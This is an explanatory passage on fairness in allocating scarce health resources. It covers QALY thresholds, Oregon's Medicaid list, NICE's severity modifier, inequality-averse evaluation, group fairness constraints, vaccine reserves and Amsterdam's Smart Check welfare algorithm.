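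NICE considers one medicine at a time, so it compares the medicine's cost per QALY with a threshold. The money for a new medicine comes out of existing budgets, which means other patients lose care. If a medicine costs £30,000 per QALY, right at the threshold, and the lost care was producing a QALY for every £15,000, the service loses two QALYs for each one it gains.

### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature began looking for an open way to ration Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It planned to cover more people by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four consumer members, a public health nurse and a social worker would rank treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top of the list.

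Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process* that cost-effectiveness theory requires dividing the cost of each service by its expected health benefit. The Oregon commission's first list, in 1990, followed that approach, using an early form of QALY. It ranked tooth caps above surgery for acute appendicitis, which can be fatal if untreated.

In an invented example, a tooth cap costs $40 and improves quality of life by 0.08 for four years, which gives 0.32 QALYs at $125 each. An appendix operation costs $6,000 and gives 45 QALYs at about $133 each, so the cap ranks higher. The price of one operation pays for 150 caps, which together give 48 QALYs.

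People who saw the list compared one tooth cap with one operation. Even someone who compares 150 caps with one operation may think that slightly better teeth for 150 people do not make up for a death. Unlike a plain sum of health gains, a welfare function that gives priority to the worse off can express this view, because the person with appendicitis would have almost no life left without the operation.

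The rule was only partly to blame for the strange placings on Oregon's 1990 list. In *Oregon's Medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found almost no rank correlation (−0.08). Many of the strange placings must have come from poor estimates of cost and benefit, which a better welfare function would not have corrected.

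The commission then largely abandoned the formula. According to Coffman, it grouped treatments into general categories and used public input and its own judgement to decide how much each category mattered. Within each category, it ranked treatments by their impact on health and their effectiveness, using cost only to break ties. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the revised list had 709 procedures, from treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top to treatment for babies born without brains at the bottom. The new list agreed better with the published estimates (a correlation of 0.39), even though cost now played almost no part in it.

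Oregon still needed federal permission, which the US health department (HHS) refused in August 1992. HHS's *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992) mainly objected that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The programme went ahead after further changes, and Coffman credits it with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people. The legislature could move the funding line but could not reorder the list. From 2008, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the ranking started from nine broad categories and put more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease.

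### The disability objection

The objection that stopped Oregon's plan also applies to the QALY. Suppose two people will die soon without a drug that costs £240,000 and would give either of them ten more years. One would live those years in perfect health and gain 10 QALYs, at £24,000 per QALY. The other has a lasting spinal injury that the value set scores at 0.6, and would gain 6 QALYs, at £40,000 per QALY. An agency with a threshold of £35,000 per QALY would pay for the first person's treatment but not the second's, although the drug works equally well for both.

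The problem arises because the QALY multiplies extra survival by the quality of life the patient can reach, as Healthcare Economist (2023) shows by splitting the formula into its parts. Schneider, in *The QALY is ableist*, reports the usual defence that the scores reflect the general public's preferences and lead to an efficient use of resources. He then points out that the public rates some health states as worse than being dead. Those states have negative scores, so extending the life of a person in one of them lowers the total, even if the treatment is free and the patient wants it.

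Scoring a disability less harshly raises the calculated value of extending a disabled person's life but lowers the calculated value of curing the disability, because both depend on the same score. If the spinal injury scores 0.8 instead of 0.6, ten extra years with it are worth 8 QALYs instead of 6, but curing it gains only 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

### Counting every added year equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US non-profit that assesses drug prices, calculates a second measure called equal value of life years gained (evLYG). It gives each added year of life the same standard quality score for every patient. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in a QALY. If the standard score is 0.85, the ten added years in the example are worth 8.5 for both patients.

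Equal scoring also treats a drug that adds five years in good health the same as one that adds five years in severe pain, even for the same patient.

The ranking of treatments can also depend on the baseline they are measured from. Suppose drug C gives ten years at a quality of 0.9, drug D gives eleven years at 0.5, and an untreated patient dies at once. Each added year counts as 0.85, whatever its quality. Compared with no treatment, C is worth 8.5 and D is worth 9.35, so D ranks higher. But if C is already the normal treatment, switching to D lowers quality by 0.4 for ten years and adds one year worth 0.85, a net loss of 3.15, so C ranks higher.

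Another alternative, health years in total, counts added years and quality improvements separately. It has its own inconsistency, because adding a third treatment to the comparison can reverse the ranking of the first two. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences* defends the measure by arguing that patients' own preferences may also violate the axiom that rules out such reversals. This defence is reasonable if the measure is meant to describe what patients want, but it is less helpful to an agency that needs a stable ranking.

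### US law on QALYs in 2026

US law restricts particular uses of the QALY but does not ban it. The Affordable Care Act forbids Medicare to use a dollars-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to determine coverage, payment or incentive programmes (quoted by the patient group AAFA, 2023). According to *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024), the Inflation Reduction Act also bars the Medicare agency from using standard QALYs when it sets maximum drug prices.

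A broader rule, *Value assessment methods* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, followed in May 2024. It covers anyone who receives money from the health department, including most hospitals and every state's Medicaid programme. These recipients may not use a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it. A hospital that ranked life-saving treatments by standard QALYs would probably break this rule. The rule seems to allow comparing two migraine drugs by QALYs, since neither extends life.

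Some disability advocates think the law goes further. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using QALYs is unlawful discrimination even when an analyst reports the evLYG alongside them. The House passed a wider ban along party lines in February 2024, but it did not become law. According to Congress.wiki, a new bill introduced in June 2025 would cover Medicaid, children's health insurance and federal employees' plans as well as Medicare. PolicyRisk's *HR3864* lists it as introduced, with no vote.

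### England's severity modifier

NICE kept the QALY and added weights to it. From 2009, it weighted QALYs by up to about 1.7 for medicines that extended life by at least three months in patients expected to live less than 24 months.

*NICE's new methods* reports that medicines approved under this end-of-life rule between 2009 and 2011 brought late-stage cancer patients an estimated 12,401 QALYs a year. Paying for them meant that other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496 QALYs a year, or roughly 1.5 to 2.2 for each one gained. If a QALY at the end of life is worth 1.7 ordinary ones, the policy produced a net benefit at the lower estimate of these losses and a net harm at the higher one. Even that weight had little support, because UK surveys typically found no public preference for an end-of-life premium, as OHE's *NICE's severity modifier* notes.

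In January 2022 NICE replaced the rule with a severity modifier, which depends on how much future health a condition takes away. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, defines the two measures it uses:

absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh

Qh is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives. Qc is the number that patients can expect with current care. NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year in both figures, so a healthy year 20 years away counts about half as much as one now. It multiplies the QALYs gained from the new medicine by whichever weight is higher.

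| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

In Wailoo's worked example, the patients are 62 years old on average and a third are women. They can expect 6.03 QALYs, compared with 11.96 for the general population at that age. The absolute shortfall is therefore 5.93 and the proportional shortfall is 0.50, so the weight is 1. These patients can hardly qualify for a higher weight through the absolute measure, because they have fewer than the required 12 QALYs to lose. To qualify through the proportional measure, they would need to lose 85% of their QALYs, leaving no more than about 1.8 with current care. A five-year-old who has lost about half of the QALYs normally expected at that age can qualify with more than 12.5 remaining.

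The age pattern is the reverse of the one the five-year limit produced in liver allocation. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues examined 555 appraisal decisions in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*. Before 2022, every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs concerned patients under 20. The end-of-life rule had applied almost exclusively to people over 40.

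NICE chose the cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision the same as under the old rule, rather than deriving them from evidence about what severity is worth. The change met that aim, with an average weight of 1.116 in the decisions NICE used for the design and later checks, and 1.125 in the 91 decisions since. NICE funded the study and employs four of its six authors, but the team could use confidential data that outside critics lacked.

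Matching the average weight does not guarantee that spending stays level, because each medicine counts equally in the calculation, whether it is for a thousand patients or a hundred thousand. The calculation also gives little information about which patients gain. Of the 81 earlier decisions that met the end-of-life rule, 91% would have received some severity weight, but only about 20% the full 1.7.

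That drop to 1.2 intensified a dispute over Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer that NICE rejected on cost even after applying a severity weight. NICE replies that not every medicine under the old rule received the full weight, and that its approval rate for advanced cancer drugs rose from 69% to 81%. That rise is weak evidence about the modifier because the drugs and their prices also changed.

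The public may want larger weights than NICE uses. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, based on 990 complete responses, found that concern for severity begins at much smaller shortfalls than NICE's cut-offs, and that respondents valued gains more highly than NICE does at almost every level of severity. In the median response, the extra value stopped rising once patients had lost about 65% of their future health, well below the level at which NICE's weighting starts. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a larger study of public preferences started its main phase in January 2026 and will report by the end of 2027.

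### The threshold and the value set in 2026

NICE has not changed the severity weights, but in April 2026, following a government decision, it raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. A medicine with the full severity weight can now cost up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70.

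The second change was to the health scores. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that on August 27, 2026, NICE adopted a new value set for a version of the EQ-5D with five answers to each question instead of three. The new scores lie closer to 1, so an extra year in poor health is worth more and an improvement in health is worth less, as in the example of the spinal injury.

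NICE tested the effect on past decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without lengthening life, such as those for migraine and eczema. The patients' symptoms and the medicines' prices had not changed. The 59% figure comes from only ten appraisals, and NICE expects modest price cuts to offset much of the rise.

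In *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) recalculated the severity weights for 39 decisions using the new EQ-5D-5L scores. Only one decision changed category, with its weight falling from 1.7 to 1.2.

### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

The severity modifier depends only on future health, not on how healthy people have been so far or whether they are rich or poor. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis instead compares the lifetime health of social groups, such as the richest and poorest fifths of the population.

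An analyst first estimates how many healthy years each group can expect from birth, and then how many QALYs a programme would add in each group. That gain depends on who has the disease, who takes up the treatment and how well it works for them. The analyst then estimates which groups lose care to fund the programme, and subtracts those losses.

Whether a programme reduces health inequality can depend on which group loses services to fund it. Suppose two groups of equal size expect an average of 60 and 74 healthy years, and a programme adds 2 years for the worse-off group. If the cuts that fund it take 1 year from each group, they end with 61 and 73, so the overall average stays at 67 and the gap shrinks from 14 years to 12. If all the cuts fall on services that the worse-off group uses, that group loses the 2 years it gained, and the averages return to 60 and 74.

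To compare distributions that differ in both average and gap, analysts often use the Atkinson index. It rests on the "equally distributed equivalent" (EDE), the level of health which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For two groups of equal size with h1 and h2 healthy years,

EDE = [(h1^(1−ε) + h2^(1−ε)) / 2]^(1/(1−ε))

Atkinson index = 1 − EDE / average

The parameter ε (epsilon) is the degree of inequality aversion. The EDE ranks distributions in the same order as alpha-fairness with α = ε. When ε is 1, the formula becomes the square root of h1 × h2. The index on its own would reward levelling down, as the Gini coefficient would, but the EDE does not because it also counts the average.

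Now suppose there is a choice between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A adds 3 years for the better-off group, and programme B adds 2 years for the worse-off group.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of the two groups | 60 and 77 | 62 and 74 |
| Average | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| EDE when ε = 1 | 67.97 | 67.73 |
| EDE when ε = 2 | 67.45 | 67.47 |

Programme A is better when ε is 1, and programme B is slightly better when ε is 2. The order changes when ε is about 1.9. A small gain for the worse-off group counts (74/60)^ε times as much as the same gain for the other group, or 1.23 times when ε is 1 and 1.52 times when ε is 2. B provides two-thirds as many years as A, so it needs a weight of about 1.5 to be better.

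### How averse the public is to inequality

Surveys usually find values of ε far above 2. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) found a median of 10.95 among 244 people, which implies that a gain for the poorest fifth of the population counts six to seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a median of 9.1 and a weight of 7.2. With ε at 9.1, programme B would beat programme A even if it added only five months for the worse-off group.

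The US survey asked people seven times to choose between two government programmes. The first programme always added seven healthy years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. The second programme always added three for the richest, but its gain for the poorest fell from eight years in the first question to two in the last. The point at which a person switched from the second programme to the first gives that person's ε.

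Most respondents never switched between the two programmes. Of the 440 whose answers the researchers could use, 132 chose the first programme every time, even when the second was better for the poor and produced more health in total. Another 154 chose the second every time, even when it left both groups with less. The median of 9.1 therefore falls between two large groups with opposite preferences, where there are few respondents. Shimamoto and colleagues warn that some people may simply have given the quickest set of answers, and their figures support this. The median answer implied a weight of 7.2 among respondents who spent at least five minutes on the questionnaire, not counting an explanatory video, but 2.6 among those who spent at least fifteen. The researchers had also excluded more than half of the 965 people surveyed because their answers were inconsistent.

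The wording of survey questions also affects the weights people give to health gains. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviewed 15 UK studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five gave mixed results. Some studies implied a weight of only 1 on a gain for the less healthy group, while one implied 66 and another gave a range with no upper limit. The two with the highest weights described the groups by social class, whereas a study that used neutral labels found weights between 2.8 and 3.9. People may think that the poor deserve priority because they are disadvantaged in other ways too, or the class labels may provoke a reaction that has little to do with health. *E-learning and health inequality aversion* reports that one standard type of question typically produces a large share of extreme answers, with many people unwilling to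 trade any equality for more total health.

Given this spread, an analyst can report the value of ε at which the decision changes and let officials judge whether their own value is above or below it. In the example, anyone who accepts one of the medians above will choose programme B, whether the value is 4 or 11. Only people with little or no aversion to inequality might choose differently, and a third of the US respondents gave answers that favoured the rich.

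A published ε does not carry over to a formula that measures a different quantity. Lifetime health differs between social groups by only a fifth or a quarter, so ε has to be large to produce a noticeable weight. An even split of nurse-days gave the two clinics benefits of 20 and 5. At that ratio of 4, an ε of 9.1 would make one more unit of benefit at the worse-off clinic worth about 300,000 units at the other.

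## Constraining differences between groups

A group fairness constraint limits how far allocations, errors or outcomes may differ between groups. This gives a disadvantaged group a guarantee that an equity weight does not, since a weight only makes the group's gains count for more. The designer has to choose which quantity to compare, and that choice can change who receives the resource.

### Equal places, equal chances and equal outcomes

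Suppose a care programme has 200 places and serves two districts, Hill and Shore, with 1,000 residents each. In Hill, 200 residents (20%) need the programme, and in Shore, 100 (10%) do. Its staff know exactly who these residents are, so the programme can help 200 of the 300, however it divides the places.

Under equal shares, also called demographic parity, the same proportion of each group gets a place, so each district gets 100 places. Under equal chances among those in need, also called equal opportunity, a person in need is equally likely to get a place in either district. There are places for two-thirds of the people in need, so Hill gets about 133 and Shore about 67. A limit on outcome gaps compares the districts after the allocation, for example by the number of residents who still need help. To make those numbers equal, the programme gives Hill 150 places and Shore 50.

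| Rule | Places for Hill and Shore | Share of those in need who get a place | Residents still in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 and 100 | 50% and 100% | 100 and 0 |
| Equal chances | 133 and 67 | 67% and 67% | 67 and 33 |
| Equal outcomes | 150 and 50 | 75% and 50% | 50 and 50 |

A limit can also allow some difference. If the proportion of residents still in need may differ by up to 2 percentage points, Hill can get from 140 to 160 places.

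Equal shares look hard to defend here, because everyone in need gets a place in Shore and only half do in Hill. They make more sense when the records of need are unreliable. If the records understate illness in one group, as spending did in Obermeyer's study, a rule that equalises chances among people with recorded need will reproduce that error in the allocation. Equal outcomes suit an agency that wants to close a gap between districts, but they give a sick person in Shore a worse chance of a place than an equally sick person in Hill.

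### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Real programmes make mistakes about who is in need. The false negative rate is the share of people in need whom the system misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people not in need whom it selects. A rule of equal error rates requires each rate to be the same in every group. Calibration requires scores to match the actual rate of need in every group, so among people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be in need.

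Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prefer equal error rates to equal shares or calibration when a health service has to ration something. Equal shares don't account for differences in how common an illness is in each group, and a calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between people. For example, if 20% of Hill residents and 10% of Shore residents are in need, a model that gives every resident their area's rate as a score is perfectly calibrated. But a programme that ranked people by those scores would fill all 200 places from Hill, more or less at random, and reach about 40 people in need.

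A model generally cannot have both properties when need rates differ. Suppose a model flags 75% of the people in need in each district, and 60% of the people it flags in each district are in need. In Hill it flags 250 people, of whom 150 are in need. The other 100 are among the 800 people in Hill who are not in need, so the false positive rate is 12.5%. In Shore it flags 125 people, of whom 75 are in need. The other 50 are among the 900 people in Shore who are not in need, so the false positive rate is 5.6%. The two rates would match if the model wrongly flagged about 62 more people in Shore, but then only 40% of the people it flagged there would be in need, compared with 60% in Hill.

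The same is true of scores. Let p be a group's need rate, a the average score of its members in need, and b the average score of the rest. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the need rate:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p × (1 − a) = (1 − p) × b

With Hill's need rate of 20%, 1 − a must be four times b, and with Shore's rate of 10%, it must be nine times b. If a and b are the same in both districts, both can be true only if b is 0 and a is 1, which means the model predicts perfectly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in 2016, and Wang and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which kind of fairness to keep.

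The choice of constraint depends on how people use the score. A doctor weighing a risky treatment needs a 30% risk to mean 30% for every patient. For a programme that only ranks people for a fixed number of places, it matters more that it misses people in need equally often in each group.

### What group constraints cost

Fairness did not reduce the total good done in Hill and Shore because every place helped one person in need. It reduces that total when a place does more good in one group than in another.

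In *The Price of Imposing Vertical Equity Through Asymmetric Outcome Constraints*, Breugem and Van Wassenhove (2022) studied rules that guarantee each group a minimum share of the total benefit. For the two clinics that share ten nurse-days, a rule that clinic B must receive at least 20% of the total health gain leads to five days each. This is the same rota as under proportional fairness, so the total health gain is again 37.5% below the maximum.

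Their main case is a family-planning organisation that sends teams to remote sites in a large African country. Donors often want a minimum share of its clients to be young women. Breugem and Van Wassenhove split the sites in each of two regions into halves by their proportion of young clients, and modelled the effect of guaranteeing an increasing share to the half with the higher proportion. Giving those sites full priority lowered the total number of clients by between 10% and almost 50%.

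Part of the loss occurred because some of these sites had fewer clients. In the semi-urban region, a visit to a site with many young women reached 28 people on average, compared with 32 elsewhere. More of the loss came from diminishing returns. When a team goes back to a site, it has already served many of the people who wanted its services. If all visits are moved to half of a group of otherwise similar sites, each of those sites gets twice as many visits. If doubling the visits to a site brings in 70% more clients, the total falls to 1.7/2, or 85%, of the original. If doubling brings in only 20% more, the total falls to 60%. Diminishing returns explain why giving these sites priority reduced the number of clients served even in the rural region, where the sites with more young women had more clients per visit.

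They also derived an upper limit on the price of fairness, which a manager can calculate from a few figures. The limit rises with the number of groups and the total share that the rules guarantee, and as the prioritised groups' potential gain falls relative to that of the others. It can be far higher than the actual price, so they suggest doing a full calculation when the limit is high.

In a second example, doses of Covid-19 vaccine are so scarce that people aged 85 and over could use them all. That group's death rate was 8,700 times that of children aged 5 to 17, and the rate for people aged 75 to 84 was 3,200 times that of the children. If each dose protected only the person who received it, splitting the doses equally between the two older groups would prevent about 32% fewer deaths than giving them all to people aged 85 and over. Splitting them equally among three groups, with people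 aged 65 to 74 as the third, would prevent 49% fewer.

### When the system knows one group better

Fairness constraints can waste far more of a resource when a system has much more information about one group than another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that equal chances and maximin can then waste nearly all of it.

Suppose a clinic has 100 places, 1,000 long-standing patients and 1,000 newcomers. In each group, 100 people are in need. The long-standing patients have full records, so the clinic can find all 100 in need. The newcomers have no records, so a place given to a newcomer goes to someone in need only one time in ten.

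| Rule | Places for long-standing patients and newcomers | People in need reached | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 100 |
| Equal chances | 9 and 91 | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 and 50 | 50 and 5 | 55 |

To give people in need the same chance in both groups, the clinic has to give the newcomers ten times as many places. The rarer the need, the fewer people in need the clinic reaches this way. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 in need, equal chances would reach about two people in total. Bachmat and Livni Navon call the price of fairness unbounded because the best possible total can be any number of times larger than the total under equal chances.

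They propose two rules that avoid this. The first is proportional fairness, with each group weighted by its size. When there are two groups of equal size, it always reaches at least half as many people as the best allocation. The second, achievable equal opportunity, counts only the people in need whom the system could have found if it had given their group everything. The clinic could have reached 100 long-standing patients or 10 newcomers, so the rule requires it to reach the same fraction of each, which again splits the places 50 and 50. With m groups, this rule always reaches at least 1/m of the largest possible number of people.

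The adapted rules allow the clinic to reach more people because they permit larger differences between groups. Under these rules, a newcomer in need has a 5% chance of a place, compared with 50% for a long-standing patient. Someone who regards the missing records as the clinic's own fault could reasonably reject this, since the clinic would not have to find people it never tried to find. Better records would help more than either rule. If the clinic could identify newcomers in need as well as it identifies long-standing patients, it could give both groups equal chances and still reach 100 people, with no loss from the constraint.

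### Reserving part of the supply

A reserve system sets aside part of a supply for particular people and allocates the rest by the ordinary ranking. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* that traditional emergency plans neglect values such as equity largely because they use a single ranking to allocate every unit. With reserves, an agency can rank people differently for different parts of the supply.

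According to MIT News, the researchers first proposed reserves for ventilators in spring 2020, then extended the idea to Covid-19 treatments and vaccines, and built a modelling tool for health officials. Pathak, Persad and colleagues report in *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* that more than a dozen states and local jurisdictions used reserves early in the vaccine rollout. SciTechDaily describes the plans of two of these states. Massachusetts' plan recommended setting aside 20% of vaccines for communities with high social vulnerability and a disproportionate share of Covid-19 cases, and the state also used a reserve for monoclonal antibodies, a Covid-19 treatment. Tennessee distributed 85% of its doses statewide, sent 10% to disadvantaged areas and kept 5% for local outbreaks.

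The size of a reserve doesn't alone determine how much it helps a group, because most members can also compete for the unreserved doses. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues warn that an agency must pay attention to the order in which it processes the categories. Suppose a county has ten doses, reserves two for residents of a poor neighbourhood, and ranks everyone by medical risk. The neighbourhood's residents rank 1st, 4th, 9th and 12th.

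If the county fills the reserve first, the two reserved doses go to ranks 1 and 4. The eight open doses then go to the highest-ranked people left, ranks 2, 3 and 5 to 10. The recipients are the top ten, the same people as without a reserve, and three of them come from the neighbourhood.

If the county allocates the eight open doses first, they go to ranks 1 to 8. The two reserved doses then go to the next residents of the neighbourhood, at ranks 9 and 12. Four neighbourhood residents now get a dose, and the person at rank 10, who lives elsewhere, does not.

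A reserve that is filled first guarantees the group a minimum share, which has no effect if the group would have received that much anyway. If the reserve is filled last, the group gets it in addition to what it wins in open competition. "20% reserved" could mean either, so officials should publish the order along with the percentage. Tennessee's reserve seems to have worked as an addition, since at least 27 counties received extra doses because of their vulnerability. If disadvantaged areas had a fifth of the population and got a proportional share of the statewide doses, they would have received 17% of the supply from that share and another 10% from the reserve.

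A reserve also needs a rule for units that nobody in the group takes up. If those units go to the next people on the general list, a reserve that is too large wastes little.

### Training a model for the allocation it will produce

The constraints so far apply to the allocation and take the predictions as given, so a fair rule can produce an unfair result when the predictions are biased. Suppose two groups each gain 2 units of benefit from every hour of care, but a model predicts only 1 unit for the second group. With twelve hours to divide, a rule that equalises predicted benefit gives 4 hours to the first group and 8 to the second. The true benefits are then 8 and 16 units.

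Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train the model with the allocation in view. For each batch of past cases, their program predicts everyone's benefit, works out the best allocation for those predictions, and then adjusts the model to reduce three quantities:

- the prediction error, averaged over everyone
- the disparity, which is how far the groups' average errors differ
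- the regret, which is how far the allocation falls short, on a measure of fair welfare, of the one that perfect predictions would have produced.

To reduce regret, the program has to compute how a small change in a prediction would alter the best allocation. Wang and Chen derived an exact formula for the single-budget case and used a general numerical method for the others. Their welfare measure applies alpha-fairness within each group and then between the groups.

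They tested the method on the 48,784 patient records released with Obermeyer's study, of which 11.4% belonged to Black patients. They constructed each patient's "true" benefit from chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs. The budget covered 30% of the cost of serving everybody. The table shows results for a simple linear model and a larger neural network, with α = 2. Lower numbers are better.

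| What the training reduced | Regret, linear model | Regret, larger network | Disparity, linear model | Disparity, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.193 | 0.139 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| Regret only | 0.229 | 0.129 | 101.3 | 71.0 |
| Regret and error | 0.130 | 0.129 | 41.7 | 27.3 |
| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 34.1 | 25.3 |

Training for all three quantities cut the linear model's regret by about a third compared with ordinary training. It cut the larger network's regret by only about 7%, because that network's predictions were already good enough to produce nearly the same allocation. At α = 0.5 and 1.5, the reduction disappeared, and some versions did worse than ordinary training.

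The evidence that the method makes predictions fairer is weaker. In the patient data, ordinary training produced a lower disparity than training for all three quantities, with both models. Adding the disparity term mainly offset an increase in disparity caused by training on regret, and adding the error term did nearly as well. The disparity term helped more in a second test, on synthetic data with three resources, where Wang and Chen could make one group's benefits lower and harder to predict. At a fairly high level of imbalance, adding the disparity term to regret lowered the disparity from 0.176 to 0.102, while adding the error term lowered it only to 0.150.

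Wang and Chen note that at α = 2, the welfare measure is also identical to ordinary alpha-fairness between individuals. The main results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method helps balance benefits between groups. The method looks most useful when an agency has to use a simple model, perhaps so that outsiders can check it, and has good data on true benefit to train it with.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

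Amsterdam tested a group fairness rule on real people in 2023. Its Smart Check system allocated investigations of welfare applicants. These are a burden, since investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

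The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them finding a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It trained a model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It sent applications with a score above 0.56 for investigation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

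| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating, so no imperfect model could have equalised all four measures. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

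In a first trial, city staff ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few agencies do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

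To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. After retraining, the shares of wrongly flagged people were almost the same in both groups. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

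The city then used the model on all incoming applications for about three months in mid-2023. This time women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city carried out more investigations than before, but they were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system.

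Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was probably too low and that the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Groups had equal shares of errors in one set of applications but not in the next. The system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

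A committee of welfare recipients and advocates had objected for a different reason, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalising the errors between groups would not have addressed this objection, because a system that wrongly investigated half of every group would still pass the city's test.

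### When a constraint hurts the group it protects

Critics of group constraints argue that a fixed rule can harm the people it was meant to help, and several of the examples support this. If an agency adopted equal shares to protect Hill, the needier district, Hill would get 33 fewer places than under equal chances. In the county with ten vaccine doses, three residents of the poor neighbourhood would be vaccinated without any reserve, but only two would be if officials treated the two reserved doses as the neighbourhood's whole allowance.

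The harm is more direct when the resource is unpleasant. If the clinic's 100 places are for an invasive test, giving sick newcomers and sick long-standing patients an equal chance of being tested means testing 91 newcomers, 82 of whom are healthy.

Other constraints hurt one group without helping anyone. Matching Shore's false positive rate to Hill's meant wrongly flagging 62 more people in Shore. A guaranteed share of the total can have a similar effect. If clinic B must receive 20% of the health gained but has room for only two nurse-days, it gains 2 units, so clinic A may gain no more than 8 and six of the ten nurse-days go unused. Breugem and Van Wassenhove suggest a second step that raises the total without making anyone worse off. Here, that step would use the six days at A, although B's share would then fall below 20%.

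These cases count against rules that demand equality or fix a group's share, but much less against minimums. A rule such as "At least 60% of people in need in each district get a place" protects Hill without requiring anyone to make Shore worse off. The designer still has to recalculate the minimum when need changes and check groups that the rule doesn't mention, such as the parents in Amsterdam.

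### Using race or sex

Enforcing a group constraint often requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Bachmat and Livni Navon, for example, give each group its own cut-off score. This raises few legal problems when the groups are districts, but more when they are defined by race or sex.

Under the US Constitution, a government body that treats people differently by race must show that the treatment is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Treating people differently by sex also requires a strong justification. In Vitolo v. Guzman (2021), a federal appeals court applied these tests to pandemic grants for restaurants. The government was processing applications from women and members of certain racial groups first, and the money was likely to run out before it reached everybody else. The court ruled that the government could not use race or sex to decide the plaintiff's place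 in the queue, but let it keep a similar priority for veterans. Tennessee defined its vaccine reserve by how disadvantaged an area was; a reserve defined by race would probably have faced the same challenge.

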